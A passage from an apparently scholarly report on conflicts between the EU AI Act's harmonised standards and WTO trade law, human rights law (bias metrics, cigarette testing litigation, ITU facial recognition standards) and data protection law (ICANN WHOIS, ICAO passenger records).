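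China had a reasonable argument under Article 2.4. Researchers had publicly broken the international standard's encryption in 2001, so China could argue that the standard was ineffective for protecting security. But the IEEE was about to finish a stronger version, 802.11i, and Article 2.4 also covers standards that are nearly complete. The secret algorithm was harder to defend because it gave domestic companies control over who could enter the market, which better security did not require.

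No panel examined these arguments. Three members of the US cabinet wrote to the Chinese government in March 2004, and Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. In April, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. It then proposed WAPI as an international standard, but in 2006 the national bodies in ISO and IEC approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China accused the IEEE of unfair lobbying, and a second attempt to have WAPI approved also failed.

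If national bodies had voted for WAPI, China could have defended a rule requiring it as based on an international standard. Instead, 802.11i became the international standard, so China would have to justify departing from it. Nevertheless, from 2009 Chinese regulators in practice approved Wi-Fi phones only if they also supported WAPI.

### Is AI a product?

The TBT Agreement covers goods, while the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and AI can be either. A hospital scanner that detects tumours, including its built-in software, is a good. Hiring software that runs on the provider's servers looks more like a service, and the AI Act regulates both.

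Young Lo Ko, a South Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, examines this split between the rules on goods and services in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (2026). In a 1997 case about Canadian magazines, the Appellate Body accepted that a single measure can fall under both. On that reasoning, the TBT Agreement would cover the Act's requirements for AI inside machinery, lifts and medical devices, but perhaps not those for online services. This matters because the GATS gives international standards much less weight than the TBT Agreement does. Ko also warns that if governments had to notify only the part of a law concerning goods, other members would learn less about its effect on trade.

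The EU has not used this defence. It notified the whole draft Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021. Da Fonseca Azevedo points out that members can notify a measure without being sure it is a technical regulation, so a panel would still have to decide. But the practice favours a broad reading of the TBT Agreement. South Korea argued in 2003 that a standard for wireless internet software belonged under the GATS, and China later said its data transfer rules fell outside the TBT Agreement, but Lachmann finds that governments have stopped raising such objections in recent cases, including the AI Act.

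Even for goods, some of the Act's duties may not count as product rules. The agreement covers production methods only if they relate to a product's characteristics, and in a 2014 case about seal products, the Appellate Body declined to specify exactly which methods do. Requirements for training data probably qualify, since the data affect how the system behaves, but a duty to report incidents to the authorities may not, since it leaves the product unchanged. Ko nevertheless considers the Act's high-risk requirements as a whole to be a technical regulation.

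### Are harmonised standards covered?

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade plainly covers harmonised standards, but it is less clear whether they count as standards or as technical regulations. The EU can argue that they are voluntary, because Article 40 of the AI Act lets a provider prove compliance another way. If they count as standards, the agreement's Code of Good Practice applies to CEN and CENELEC. Another government can still bring a case if the EU fails to make them follow the code and that government's trade suffers significantly.

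A complainant would answer that a standard can be mandatory in practice. The tuna ruling partly supports this argument. American law let anyone sell tuna without a dolphin-safe label, but the Appellate Body still classed the label rules as a technical regulation because nobody could make a dolphin-safe claim without following them. Harmonised standards are less restrictive, since a provider that departs from EN 18286 faces extra cost and uncertainty but can still sell its product. A panel would therefore probably treat the standard as voluntary.

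Governments' views on whether a standard is really voluntary tend to change with their position in the dispute. According to Lachmann, the United States objected that a Chinese draft standard on vehicle cybersecurity was voluntary only on the surface. When China complained about a European scheme for certifying the security of IT products, the EU replied that the standard was voluntary and that going without a certificate had no significant consequences.

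The AI Act is mandatory whatever the status of its supporting standards. A complainant could therefore challenge the Act directly, as Peru did with the EU's sardines rule, and argue that the EU should have based its requirements on ISO and IEC standards.

### Do ISO and IEC standards count as relevant?

ISO and IEC should pass the test from the tuna case, because national bodies can join without an invitation from existing members. The EU would find this hard to dispute, since its 2018 trade agreement with Japan names both organisations as sources of relevant international standards, provided they follow the six principles.

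Actual participation is less balanced. In 2024 SC 42 had 40 participating and 25 observing members, and da Fonseca Azevedo notes that few came from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. The Appellate Body has said that practical disadvantages count as well as formal ones, but it was discussing the rules for joining a standards body. Low participation from these regions is therefore weaker evidence that SC 42 is not open than a barrier to joining would be. Export controls that kept some members' experts out would be a more serious objection.

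The sardines ruling also sets a low bar for relevance, since a standard only has to bear on the subject of the regulation. Many SC 42 texts on risk management, data quality and AI terminology seem to meet this test. ISO/IEC 42001 is a harder case because it deals with organisations, while the TBT Agreement defines a standard as a document about products or related production methods. In the tobacco case, the panel did not treat guidelines under a World Health Organization treaty as an international standard because they did not fit that definition.

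This argument is risky for the EU because a panel would probably have to treat ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act's own quality management rules consistently. If the standard is too far removed from products to count, the Act's rules may be too, and Article 2.4 would then not apply to them. If the Act's rules are close enough to products, the standard may be as well.

The conflict over terminology is clearer. ISO/IEC 22989, the SC 42 standard on AI concepts, describes an AI system as working towards objectives that humans define. The AI Act also covers systems with "implicit objectives", so it may apply to products that the ISO/IEC definition leaves out. When China objected that the Act's definition was too broad, the EU replied that it drew on the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That is a weak defence under Article 2.4, because countries join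 the OECD by invitation, much like the AIDCP.

### Can fundamental rights make a standard "inappropriate"?

The AI Act requires standards writers to consider existing international standards that are consistent with "Union values, fundamental rights and interests". If an ISO or IEC standard fails this condition, the EU would have to show that its reason for not using the standard is also valid under Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

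Article 2.2 does not list fundamental rights among its objectives, but the list is open. In the sardines case both sides accepted market transparency and fair competition as legitimate, and in the tuna case the judges accepted the protection of dolphins. A panel would probably accept protection against discrimination too. The omission matters more for Article 2.5, whose presumption applies only to the listed objectives. The EU's notification named consumer protection, health and safety, which would help the EU claim the presumption, but it could not easily do so for a rule that exists only to protect rights.

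The burden of proof also favours the EU. A complainant would have to show that an ISO or IEC standard is an effective and appropriate way to achieve all the Act's objectives. That is difficult if the standard protects the organisation using AI more than the people the AI affects, which is how the Commission's researchers describe international AI standards in general. In the tuna case, the panel found that Mexico had not proved that the AIDCP standard could protect dolphins at the level the United States had chosen. The Appellate Body did not review that finding, but the EU could use the same reasoning to defend its own level of protection.

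There are good counterarguments. SC 42's standards often let users set their own thresholds, so a company could follow one and still protect applicants well. Article 2.4 also requires governments to use the relevant parts of a standard, so a weakness in how a standard treats bias would not excuse the EU from using its definitions or testing methods. The EU would also need evidence. It lost the sardines case partly because it could not support its claim about what consumers believed.

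The strongest objection is that other governments could use the same argument. China, for example, requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". If a government could reject any international standard by pointing to its own values, Article 2.4 would impose almost no limit on AI rules. Ko sees the underlying difficulty as disagreement between countries about bias and privacy, for cultural and political reasons, which makes common standards hard to write. Electrical standards, by contrast, can set limits for voltage or leakage current.

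A panel could avoid this problem by asking specifically how the departure protects the right. The EU could explain why a quality management standard must cover harm to job applicants, and the Commission gave a similar reason for not accepting ISO/IEC 42001. It would struggle to explain why protecting rights requires numbering risk categories differently or using a new term for the same test. Ko also sees a possible conflict with Article 5.4 if the EU judged ISO and IEC standards too weak on fundamental rights and imposed common specifications instead.

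### What members have said in the committee

China raised concerns about the draft AI Act in the TBT Committee in March 2022. It asked the EU to narrow the definition of AI and drop the authorities' right to see source code. It also said that no provider could guarantee training data "free of errors and complete", as the draft required. Later in 2022 and in 2023, it questioned the conformity assessment rules and the size of the fines. The EU answered that authorities would have to give reasons before seeing source code and that the fines were modelled on its data protection law.

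The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". European industry had asked for similar changes, so this wording is not necessarily a concession to China. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the exchange to explain its rules and took little input from it, and da Fonseca Azevedo calls the committee's discussions superficial.

Ko shows how some of these complaints could become legal claims. The TBT Agreement forbids conformity checks that are stricter than necessary to give an importing country "adequate confidence" in a product. Requiring flawless data might breach that rule, and so might requiring a new assessment after every minor update to a system that keeps learning. Giving outside assessors access to a trained model could also conflict with the duty to protect confidential business information. The Act's qualifications weaken all three claims.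 For example, it requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification".

In November 2025 the committee held a session on standards for AI and other emerging technologies. Members use such sessions to discuss general problems without accusing each other of breaking the rules. They also continued to complain about individual digital measures that year. The United States questioned EU test rules for data recorders in heavy vehicles, and Japan raised concerns about changes to Vietnam's cybersecurity law.

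Some of the argument has moved to the WTO's services council, where China attacked the EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act as disguised protectionism in June 2026 (Kanth 2026, *WTO*). China relied on the EU's commitments to open its markets for software, data processing and computer repair. A similar complaint about cloud-based AI would avoid the question of whether AI is a product, but could not rely on the strong duty in Article 2.4.

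### Disputes without an Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Panels still issue rulings, but a losing government can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, which Lachmann calls appealing "into the void". The ruling then has no binding force, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate with tariffs. Indonesia appealed in this way in 2022 after losing to the EU over its export ban on nickel ore.

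Whether a WTO case against the AI Act could reach a binding decision depends on who complains. The EU and China both belong to an arrangement, set up in 2020, under which arbitrators hear appeals in place of the Appellate Body. In July 2025, arbitrators used it to rule on an EU complaint about Chinese court orders in patent cases. China could therefore pursue a case against the Act to a binding decision. The United States has not joined, so either side could block the outcome of a US case against the Act.

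China may have other reasons to hold back. Lachmann suggests that governments hesitate to challenge measures they might want to use themselves, and China already has mandatory national standards for AI. None of the digital trade concerns in the study had become a formal dispute by late 2025. Members have raised trade concerns more often since the Appellate Body stopped working, which lets them keep pressing each other without risking a ruling against their own policies.

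Companies have even fewer options. Since 1999, the EU's Court of Justice has held that, with narrow exceptions, nobody can challenge an EU law in EU courts for breaching WTO agreements. A foreign provider that believes the AI Act ignores a relevant ISO or IEC standard must persuade its own government to complain at the WTO.

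## Conflicts with human rights law

The EU's best defence at the WTO is that its AI rules protect rights that ISO and IEC standards neglect. This defence assumes that a technical standard can protect a right, which many lawyers doubt because engineers and judges decide in different ways how much harm is tolerable.

### Acceptable risk and proportionality

Standards writers want a test that gives the same result in any laboratory. For a gas boiler, they can set a limit on carbon monoxide, and every boiler below the limit passes. Engineers accept the remaining risk once they have reduced it as far as is reasonable. The AI Act adopts this method. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until they can judge the remaining risk "acceptable".

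A judge hearing a rights claim starts with one person's situation. Article 52 of the EU Charter allows limits on most rights, but a limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. The European Convention on Human Rights sets much the same conditions for limits on privacy and free expression. Using a camera that recognises faces with 99.9% accuracy may therefore be lawful at a passport gate but unlawful at a demonstration.

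In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered error rates when it reviewed a directive under which police screen air passengers' booking data. When officers checked the people flagged by the automated screening, they found that at least five out of six were false alarms. The Court set no maximum error rate and still upheld the directive on a strict reading, partly because an officer had to review each match before anyone acted on it.

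Some rights cannot be balanced against other interests. A state may not deport anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture. In *Saadi v Italy* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the Italian government's argument that the danger a terrorism suspect posed should be weighed against the risk he faced in Tunisia. Suppose a government uses an AI system to sort asylum claims, and a standard accepts wrongful refusals in 2% of cases. Human officials may make more mistakes, but a wrongly refused claimant who faces torture can still stop the deportation, and the government cannot use the standard as a defence.

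Even an accurate prediction can violate a right. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums, and an EU directive allowed this as an exception where reliable statistics supported it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception as incompatible with equality between the sexes, and its ruling did not depend on the statistics being wrong. A standard that tests only how well a model predicts would not detect this problem.

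Engineers and judges differ less than they may seem to, since courts mostly accept speed limits and pollution limits, which also put a number on harm to people. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites an EU law on boats that sets the maximum noise level in decibels. In that law, the legislature made the political choice and left the technical details to the standards bodies. The AI Act sets no such figure for accuracy, so whoever writes the test may also make the political choice.

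### A hiring tool that passes its test

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a hiring tool selects 300 of the men and 250 of the women. The women's selection rate, 25%, is 0.83 times the men's rate of 30%. Under the "four-fifths rule", from guidelines that American enforcement agencies adopted in 1978, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, so the tool passes.

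A statistician would look at the same figures differently. If the tool treated men and women alike, it would select about 27.5% of each group, and chance alone would produce some gap between them. The standard error of that gap is about two percentage points:

√(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.020

The actual gap of five points is 2.5 standard errors (z ≈ 2.5). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about once in 80 times. The tool therefore passes the ratio test even though it almost certainly treats the two groups differently.

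With small numbers, the ratio errs the other way. If the tool selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails, although one different decision would have closed the gap. Under the American guidelines, smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are too small. A standard that copied only the 0.8 threshold would leave out both qualifications.

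EU law sets no fixed ratio for identifying indirect discrimination. Under the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not appear large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted over a long period.

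The justification for a gap matters as much as its size. In 2017 the Court considered a Greek rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. It doubted that the rule was necessary, since much police work needs no particular height and the police could test fitness directly. By the same reasoning, a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.95 could be unlawful if a useless criterion caused the gap, and a tool with a ratio of 0.7 could be lawful if it measured a skill the job requires.

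If a cited standard contained the four-fifths rule, the provider would have a presumption in its favour under the AI Act, but the employer could still have to disprove discrimination under equality law. An applicant could use the 30% and 25% figures in an employment tribunal to argue that the employer had discriminated, and if the judge found them sufficient, the burden of proof would shift to the employer.

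### What is known about the European standard on bias

JTC 21 has a draft standard, prEN 18283, on "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems". Article 10 of the AI Act also addresses bias, requiring providers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Testing for such biases may require sensitive data about applicants, which data protection law restricts.

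Neither the title nor the Act shows whether the draft contains a threshold, but there are reasons to expect that it does not. The Commission has said that standards should avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a threshold for discrimination would interpret one. SC 42's report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes several measures of fairness, but as a technical report it cannot impose requirements. Galvagna, who interviewed JTC 21 experts, described the committee's standards as focused on procedure and documentation. Her interviews predate the final Act, though, and the committee may have changed its approach since.

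A standard without a pass mark can still influence the result through its choice of measures. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics accused it of penalising African Americans, while its maker showed that it was fair by another measure. Both can be right. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, in which 500 and 200 people respectively go on to reoffend:

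| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the software flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 200 (40%) | 80 (10%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to receive one. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, imperfect software cannot equalise the reliability of its flags and the rates of both kinds of error at once. A judge would want to know what follows from a flag, since a longer prison sentence does more harm than an offer of counselling, but none of the measures in the table include that information.

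Averages can also hide differences between groups. A face recognition system that makes errors for 1% of people in three groups and 9% in a fourth has the same average error rate across groups as one that makes errors for 3% of people in every group. Gornet and Maxwell found averages of this kind among the fairness measures in a study by NIST, the American standards agency. Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served reveals the gap, but the result can change a lot after a small change in the test.

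### Cigarette tests and the right to health

The most complete court record of a standard conflicting with human rights comes from tobacco. The EU's 2014 tobacco directive limits each cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A machine smokes the cigarette, drawing in fresh air through tiny holes that manufacturers make in the filter, and this air dilutes the smoke. A smoker's lips and fingers cover most of the holes.

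In June 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested cigarettes by the Canadian Intense method, in which laboratories tape over the holes in the filter and set the machine to puff more like a person. Every filter cigarette on the Dutch market far exceeded the limits, according to the judgment of the Rotterdam District Court, Rechtbank Rotterdam (2022). In a later RIVM study for the food safety authority, *Een vergelijking tussen de WHO Intense-methode en de ISO methode*, no brand met the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and three met the limit for nicotine. The study measured amounts that were, at the extreme, more than 15 times those given by the ISO method. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on TabakNee, a website that campaigns against the tobacco industry, puts the average at two to three times.

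Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, asked the food safety authority in 2018 to take the cigarettes off the market. Fourteen others joined the request, including a hospital, several doctors' associations and the city of Amsterdam. The authority refused because the directive allowed only the ISO methods, and the cigarettes passed under them. The Rotterdam court later held that only the foundation was entitled to make the request, and that even a federation of cancer patients' organisations had too indirect an interest in the emission limits.

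The foundation's argument had a basis in the directive, which defines emissions as substances released when a product "is used as intended". But it also raised a question of fundamental rights. In 2020 the Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice whether a method that ignored how people smoke violated the Charter's provisions on the rights of the child (Article 24) and health care (Article 35). The Dutch court also asked whether it mattered that the tobacco industry had helped to write the standards and that the public could not freely read them.

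*Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment in case C-160/20, shows that the judges said little about rights. They refused to assess the method using the studies put before them because those studies were newer than the directive, and a court judges a law by what was known when the legislature adopted it. Researchers had known about the filter holes for decades, but the Dutch questions rested on the recent measurements. The Court also held that the industry's involvement did not invalidate the method, because the World Health Organization treaty that requires states to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests does not rule out all participation.

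The judges were more receptive to the arguments about access to the standards. The ISO standards bound companies, which can obtain the text from national standards bodies, but could not bind the general public until the EU published them in its Official Journal. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to find a method that suited cigarettes smoked as intended and provided a high level of health protection, especially for young people. In *Transparency and Legal Certainty of the References to International Standards*, a commentary for EU Law Live, Volpato called the judgment a milestone.

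The Rotterdam court followed this reasoning in November 2022. It held that the authority could not use the ISO standards against the foundation and that the ISO method did not fit the directive. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reported that the authority had six weeks to start enforcing the law properly. The state secretary for health explained in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2022), that manufacturers could still use the ISO method, but the authority could no longer rely on it to reject a private request for enforcement. The state secretary shared the foundation's concerns about the method.

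All parties appealed, including the foundation. The Dutch appeals tribunal for trade and industry sent further questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in April 2026 that people who have had access to the ISO standards cannot demand another method. The foundation had consulted the standards for its own case. On 13 October 2026 the tribunal annulled the Rotterdam judgment. Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that the tribunal's ruling is final.

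This outcome can reasonably be defended. If each country could choose its own test, the same cigarette might be legal in Belgium and illegal in the Netherlands, which the directive was meant to prevent. The 10 mg limit also depends on the method used to measure it, so a stricter test would in effect lower the limit without a vote. Yet *Cigarette emissions* (2026), by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, objects that national authorities can no longer act on better measurements, even when these show higher exposure. Only the EU can now change the method, and the directive has authorised the Commission to adapt it to scientific progress since 2014.

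In eight years of litigation, the Court of Justice never decided whether the method violates the right to health care or the rights of the child. The foundation won in 2022 because the standards had not been published, but it lost in 2026 because it had read them. Rights claims against an AI standard could fail in a similar way. A challenge to the Commission's decision to cite such a standard would probably have to rely on evidence from before the decision, but bias often comes to light only after a system has been used on many people.

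### Facial recognition at the ITU

The ITU has published standards for video surveillance since 2009. Citing leaked documents, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing new standards for facial recognition and for monitoring cities and vehicles. The companies included the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

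According to the newspaper, the facial recognition proposals described uses as well as technology, such as police matching people in public places against a blacklist and employers recording who came to work. The proposals also covered what systems should store about a face, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars.

Only some of these proposals became standards. In June 2019 an ITU study group adopted a Recommendation on "smart" street lights, proposed by ZTE and China Telecom, that provides for lamp posts that can carry cameras. That year another group approved an architecture for "intelligent visual surveillance", meaning video systems that analyse what they record. The fate of the facial recognition drafts is harder to trace, because the ITU publishes its finished Recommendations for free but reserves most working papers for members.

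Critics argued that a list of police uses belongs in a policy document, and that putting it in a technical standard makes the uses look routine. Article 19, a freedom of expression group based in London, added that hardly any experts in human rights or data protection attended the meetings. Critics also worried about the texts' influence abroad, because many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU Recommendations as national policy, and some were already buying Chinese surveillance equipment.

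The main defence is that Recommendations are voluntary and each state decides what its police may do with the equipment. Common formats also have ordinary benefits, such as letting a city buy cameras from one company and software from another. APC, an international network that campaigns for internet rights, took a middle position in its submission to the UN human rights office, which has examined standard-setting. APC wrote that standards do not fully determine how people use or abuse a technology but are critical to what the technology makes possible.

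Two court cases on facial recognition partly support the defenders of technical standards, because the judges examined what the police had done and did not need to examine a standard. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the police had used facial recognition to find a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his rights to privacy and free expression, since he had endangered nobody. In 2020 an English appeals court ruled against South Wales Police because the rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.

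The defence is weaker for the data fields. A field for race makes it easier for police to sort people by race, regardless of national law on arrests. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned most systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, so a company that built this function for the EU market could break the law by following a standard. The ban does not stop a European company from selling such a system elsewhere. Anyone tracked with it by police there would have to sue their own government, because no human rights court can hear a case against the ITU.

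### Can standards deal with rights at all?

Marion Ho-Dac, a French law professor who also volunteers on France's AI standards committee, thinks technical standards can and should address fundamental rights. Earlier EU product laws of this type protected health and safety, and the AI Act adds fundamental rights. She argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a standard that left rights out would therefore cover only part of the law it supports. She also expects standards to make engineers more aware of rights they might otherwise ignore.

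Her opponents hold that decisions about rights belong to political institutions and courts. A case that Ho-Dac cites shows why a single European test could be hard to write. The city of Bonn banned a laser game in which players simulated killing each other, saying it violated human dignity. In 2004 the Court of Justice accepted the ban, although the game was lawful in Britain, where the equipment came from. Both countries protected human dignity but reached different answers about the same product.

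Gornet and Maxwell argue that no standard can certify respect for rights, because violations depend too much on context and need a judge to establish them. They compare setting a fairness threshold to deciding how much discrimination is acceptable. Such a threshold would also let companies stop improving once their product was "fair enough", and customers might read the CE mark as proof that a system respects their rights.

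They still see a use for standards. A standard can define terms, list the known measures of fairness, describe how to assess risks and specify what a provider should disclose. It should leave regulators and judges to choose the measure for a particular use, set the acceptable result and decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

The police lost the South Wales case partly because they had never checked whether their software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. If a standard had required the manufacturer to report error rates by race and sex, the police, and later the court, could have checked them, but those rates would not have settled whether the police should scan a crowd in Cardiff.

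Under this division of labour, a provider could document a poor choice carefully and still benefit from a presumption of conformity, because a cited standard creates that presumption whether or not it contains a threshold. Gornet and Maxwell recognise this problem and doubt that harmonised standards on rights are desirable at all. A good annex would reduce the problem by listing as covered only the procedural duties that the standard addresses.

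The other weakness is that the law may not make the value judgements either. Galvagna calls this a "regulatory gap", because the Act is vague, the standards bodies lack the expertise and legitimacy to clarify it, and the decision falls to the company selling the product. In the hiring example, the provider would choose the measure, judge the gap of five points acceptable and record its reasons, and outsiders might not examine them until an applicant sued. Galvagna proposes that the Commission or a public benchmarking institute write common specifications on the points that standards leave open. Wider participation by civil society would help but would not supply the missing political decisions. She warns that her findings rest on a small number of interviews, but her reasoning about the gap comes mainly from the text of the draft Act, and the final Act kept most of the vague wording.

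More recent work suggests that politics influences the standards committees anyway. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) finds that the Commission has, by its own admission, intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, and that its officials have actively participated in working group discussions, especially about fundamental rights. Much of the paper's evidence comes from off-the-record conversations, which other researchers cannot check.

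The Commission's involvement partly addresses the complaint that private experts decide questions of rights, since its officials are accountable to elected institutions. Hennessy and Mügge warn that it could also damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Job applicants gain little additional say, since they still cannot read JTC 21's minutes to learn what the officials argued for.

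## Conflicts with data protection law

Data protection is a right in the EU Charter, but unlike dignity or equality it has its own detailed statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and regulators who can fine a company before anyone sues. This makes it easier to tell when a technical rule contradicts data protection law. Narrow conflicts have arisen twice, when technical rules required first companies that sell internet domain names, and later EU member states, to do things that data protection law forbade.

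### ICANN and the public list of domain owners

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. It cannot pass laws, but companies that want to sell names ending in .com or .org, called registrars, must sign its contract. For almost two decades the contract required registrars to publish each domain owner's name, postal address, email address and phone number in an open directory called WHOIS. Engineers started the directory in the 1980s so that network operators could reach each other. Later, police, trademark lawyers and spammers used it too. A person who set up a website for a local support group had to put their home address online or pay a service to list the service's address instead.

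European data protection authorities said in 2003 that they saw no legal ground for making private individuals publish such details. In 2008 ICANN introduced a procedure for conflicts between WHOIS and privacy law, under which a registrar could ask for an exemption, but only after it had received notice of an investigation, a lawsuit or similar action. Nobody had formally used the procedure when ICANN reviewed it in 2014. In 2017 ICANN began to accept a written statement from a law enforcement or regulatory agency instead, but registrars still depended on an agency's willingness to write one.

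Under the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and which applied from 25 May 2018, a registrar that kept publishing domain owners' details risked a heavy fine. If it stopped, it risked losing its right to sell domain names. In October 2017 the Dutch data protection authority found that unlimited publication of the details of .amsterdam and .frl owners already broke Dutch law. ICANN then said it would hold off from enforcing its contract against companies that departed from it for data protection reasons, if they explained their plans. It also asked the European authorities to delay enforcing the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, replied that the GDPR did not allow a moratorium for individual organisations.

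On 17 May 2018, eight days before the deadline, ICANN's board adopted an emergency rule, the Temporary Specification. Its contracts let the board impose such rules by a two-thirds vote, for 90 days at a time and no more than a year. Registrars still had to collect all the same data as before, but they now had to hide most personal details from the public. They also had to offer a web form or an anonymised email address for contacting the domain's owner, and to disclose the hidden details to people with a legitimate interest, such as a trademark owner pursuing a counterfeiter.

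The emergency rule ended the conflict over publishing the data but not the one over collecting it. ICANN's contract also required contact details for an administrative and a technical contact, who might be employees or outside contractors. EPAG, a German registrar in the Canadian Tucows group, told ICANN that it would no longer collect them. ICANN sued on the day the GDPR took effect. According to Domain Name Wire (2018), a trade news site, EPAG argued that it did not necessarily have a contract with these people and that it was still collecting the owner's details.

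The Regional Court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to collect the data. According to Pinsent Masons' *ICANN loses injunction bid in dispute over WHOIS data in Germany* (2018), the court held that ICANN had not shown, as the GDPR requires, that it needed the extra contacts, which customers had previously given voluntarily. ICANN had compared WHOIS to public trademark registers, but the judges pointed out that those registers rest on international agreements and WHOIS does not.

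ICANN appealed and asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice if the GDPR's scope was unclear (ICANN, 2018). The court refused the order in August 2018, saying it did not need to interpret the GDPR to decide the case, and rejected a final request for review in September. The case offers little guidance for later disputes, because the only ruling that applied the GDPR was a preliminary one at first instance.

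The permanent policy gave EPAG most of what it had wanted. ICANN's stakeholders negotiated it to replace the emergency rule, and the board approved its main points in May 2019, when that rule reached its one-year limit. The final Registration Data Policy came out in February 2024 and became compulsory in August 2025. It drops the administrative contact and makes the technical contact optional. Most owners' personal details stay hidden, and anyone who wants them must request them and give a reason.

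EU legislators have since partly reversed the result. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, adopted in 2022, requires registrars to collect an email address and phone number for a domain's administrator, if different from the owner. This is close to what ICANN had asked for in Bonn. It gives registrars a statutory basis for collecting the data, which ICANN's contract could not provide.

### ICAO and airline passenger records

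ICANN could change its own contracts when they conflicted with the law. In aviation, a United Nations agency set the technical rules, and a Security Council resolution supported them.

Passenger name records are the details that airlines store when someone books a flight, such as the route, the payment method, contact details and baggage. Police and border agencies use them to look for suspects and to pick out travellers for checks. The EU had negotiated an agreement on sending these records to Canada, but the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to review the draft first. In Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, the Court held that the EU could not conclude the agreement in that form. It accepted that governments may collect booking data on all passengers, but found that the draft breached the Charter's protection of privacy and personal data. It set these conditions, among others:

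- Canada could not receive sensitive data, such as information revealing a passenger's religion, without a precise and solid justification.
- Canadian agencies could keep the data after a passenger had left only if there was objective evidence that the passenger might pose a risk. The draft allowed them to keep everyone's data for five years.
- Access to the data during the passenger's stay had to depend on new circumstances and, except in urgent cases, on prior review by a court or independent body.

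Five months later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2396, a binding counter-terrorism measure. It required all UN members to develop the ability to collect and analyse passenger records "in furtherance of" the standards of ICAO, the aviation agency, as the Council of the European Union noted in a 2021 decision. ICAO's existing rules on the subject were thin, so it set up a task force to write new ones. The European Commission warned in 2019 that the new rules would bind any EU member state that did not notify a difference under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention. The EU is not a member of ICAO, so it could act only through its member states. *Council Decision (EU) 2019/2107* (2019) set the position they should take in ICAO, with safeguards close to those the Court had required for Canada.

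ICAO's Council adopted the standards on 23 June 2020, according to the Commission proposal reproduced in EU Monitor's *EU position in the International Civil Aviation Organization as regards Amendment 28* (2021). Many of them contain protections that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have favoured, such as limits on the use of sensitive data and independent oversight. The problem was Standard 9.34, which forbids states from blocking the transfer of passenger records to a country whose system complies with ICAO's standards, or from penalising airlines for sending them. States may keep stronger protection, but only if it does not conflict with the other standards.

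A country outside Europe could meet every ICAO standard and keep all visitors' records for five years, the maximum that ICAO recommends. If France let airlines send that country the records, it would allow a transfer of the kind the Court rejected in the Canadian case. If France stopped the airlines, it would breach Standard 9.34. The conflict is narrow, but ICAO's assurance that states may give data stronger protection does not clearly remove it.

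The EU responded by using Article 38. In January 2021 the governments received the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2021), which set out the difference that member states should notify. Germany noted in a statement that the difference concerned only Standard 9.34. It wanted EU states to remain able to make transfers conditional on full respect for EU data protection rules. Germany also pointed out that the Commission and the Council still disagreed on whether member states needed a Council decision before notifying a difference.

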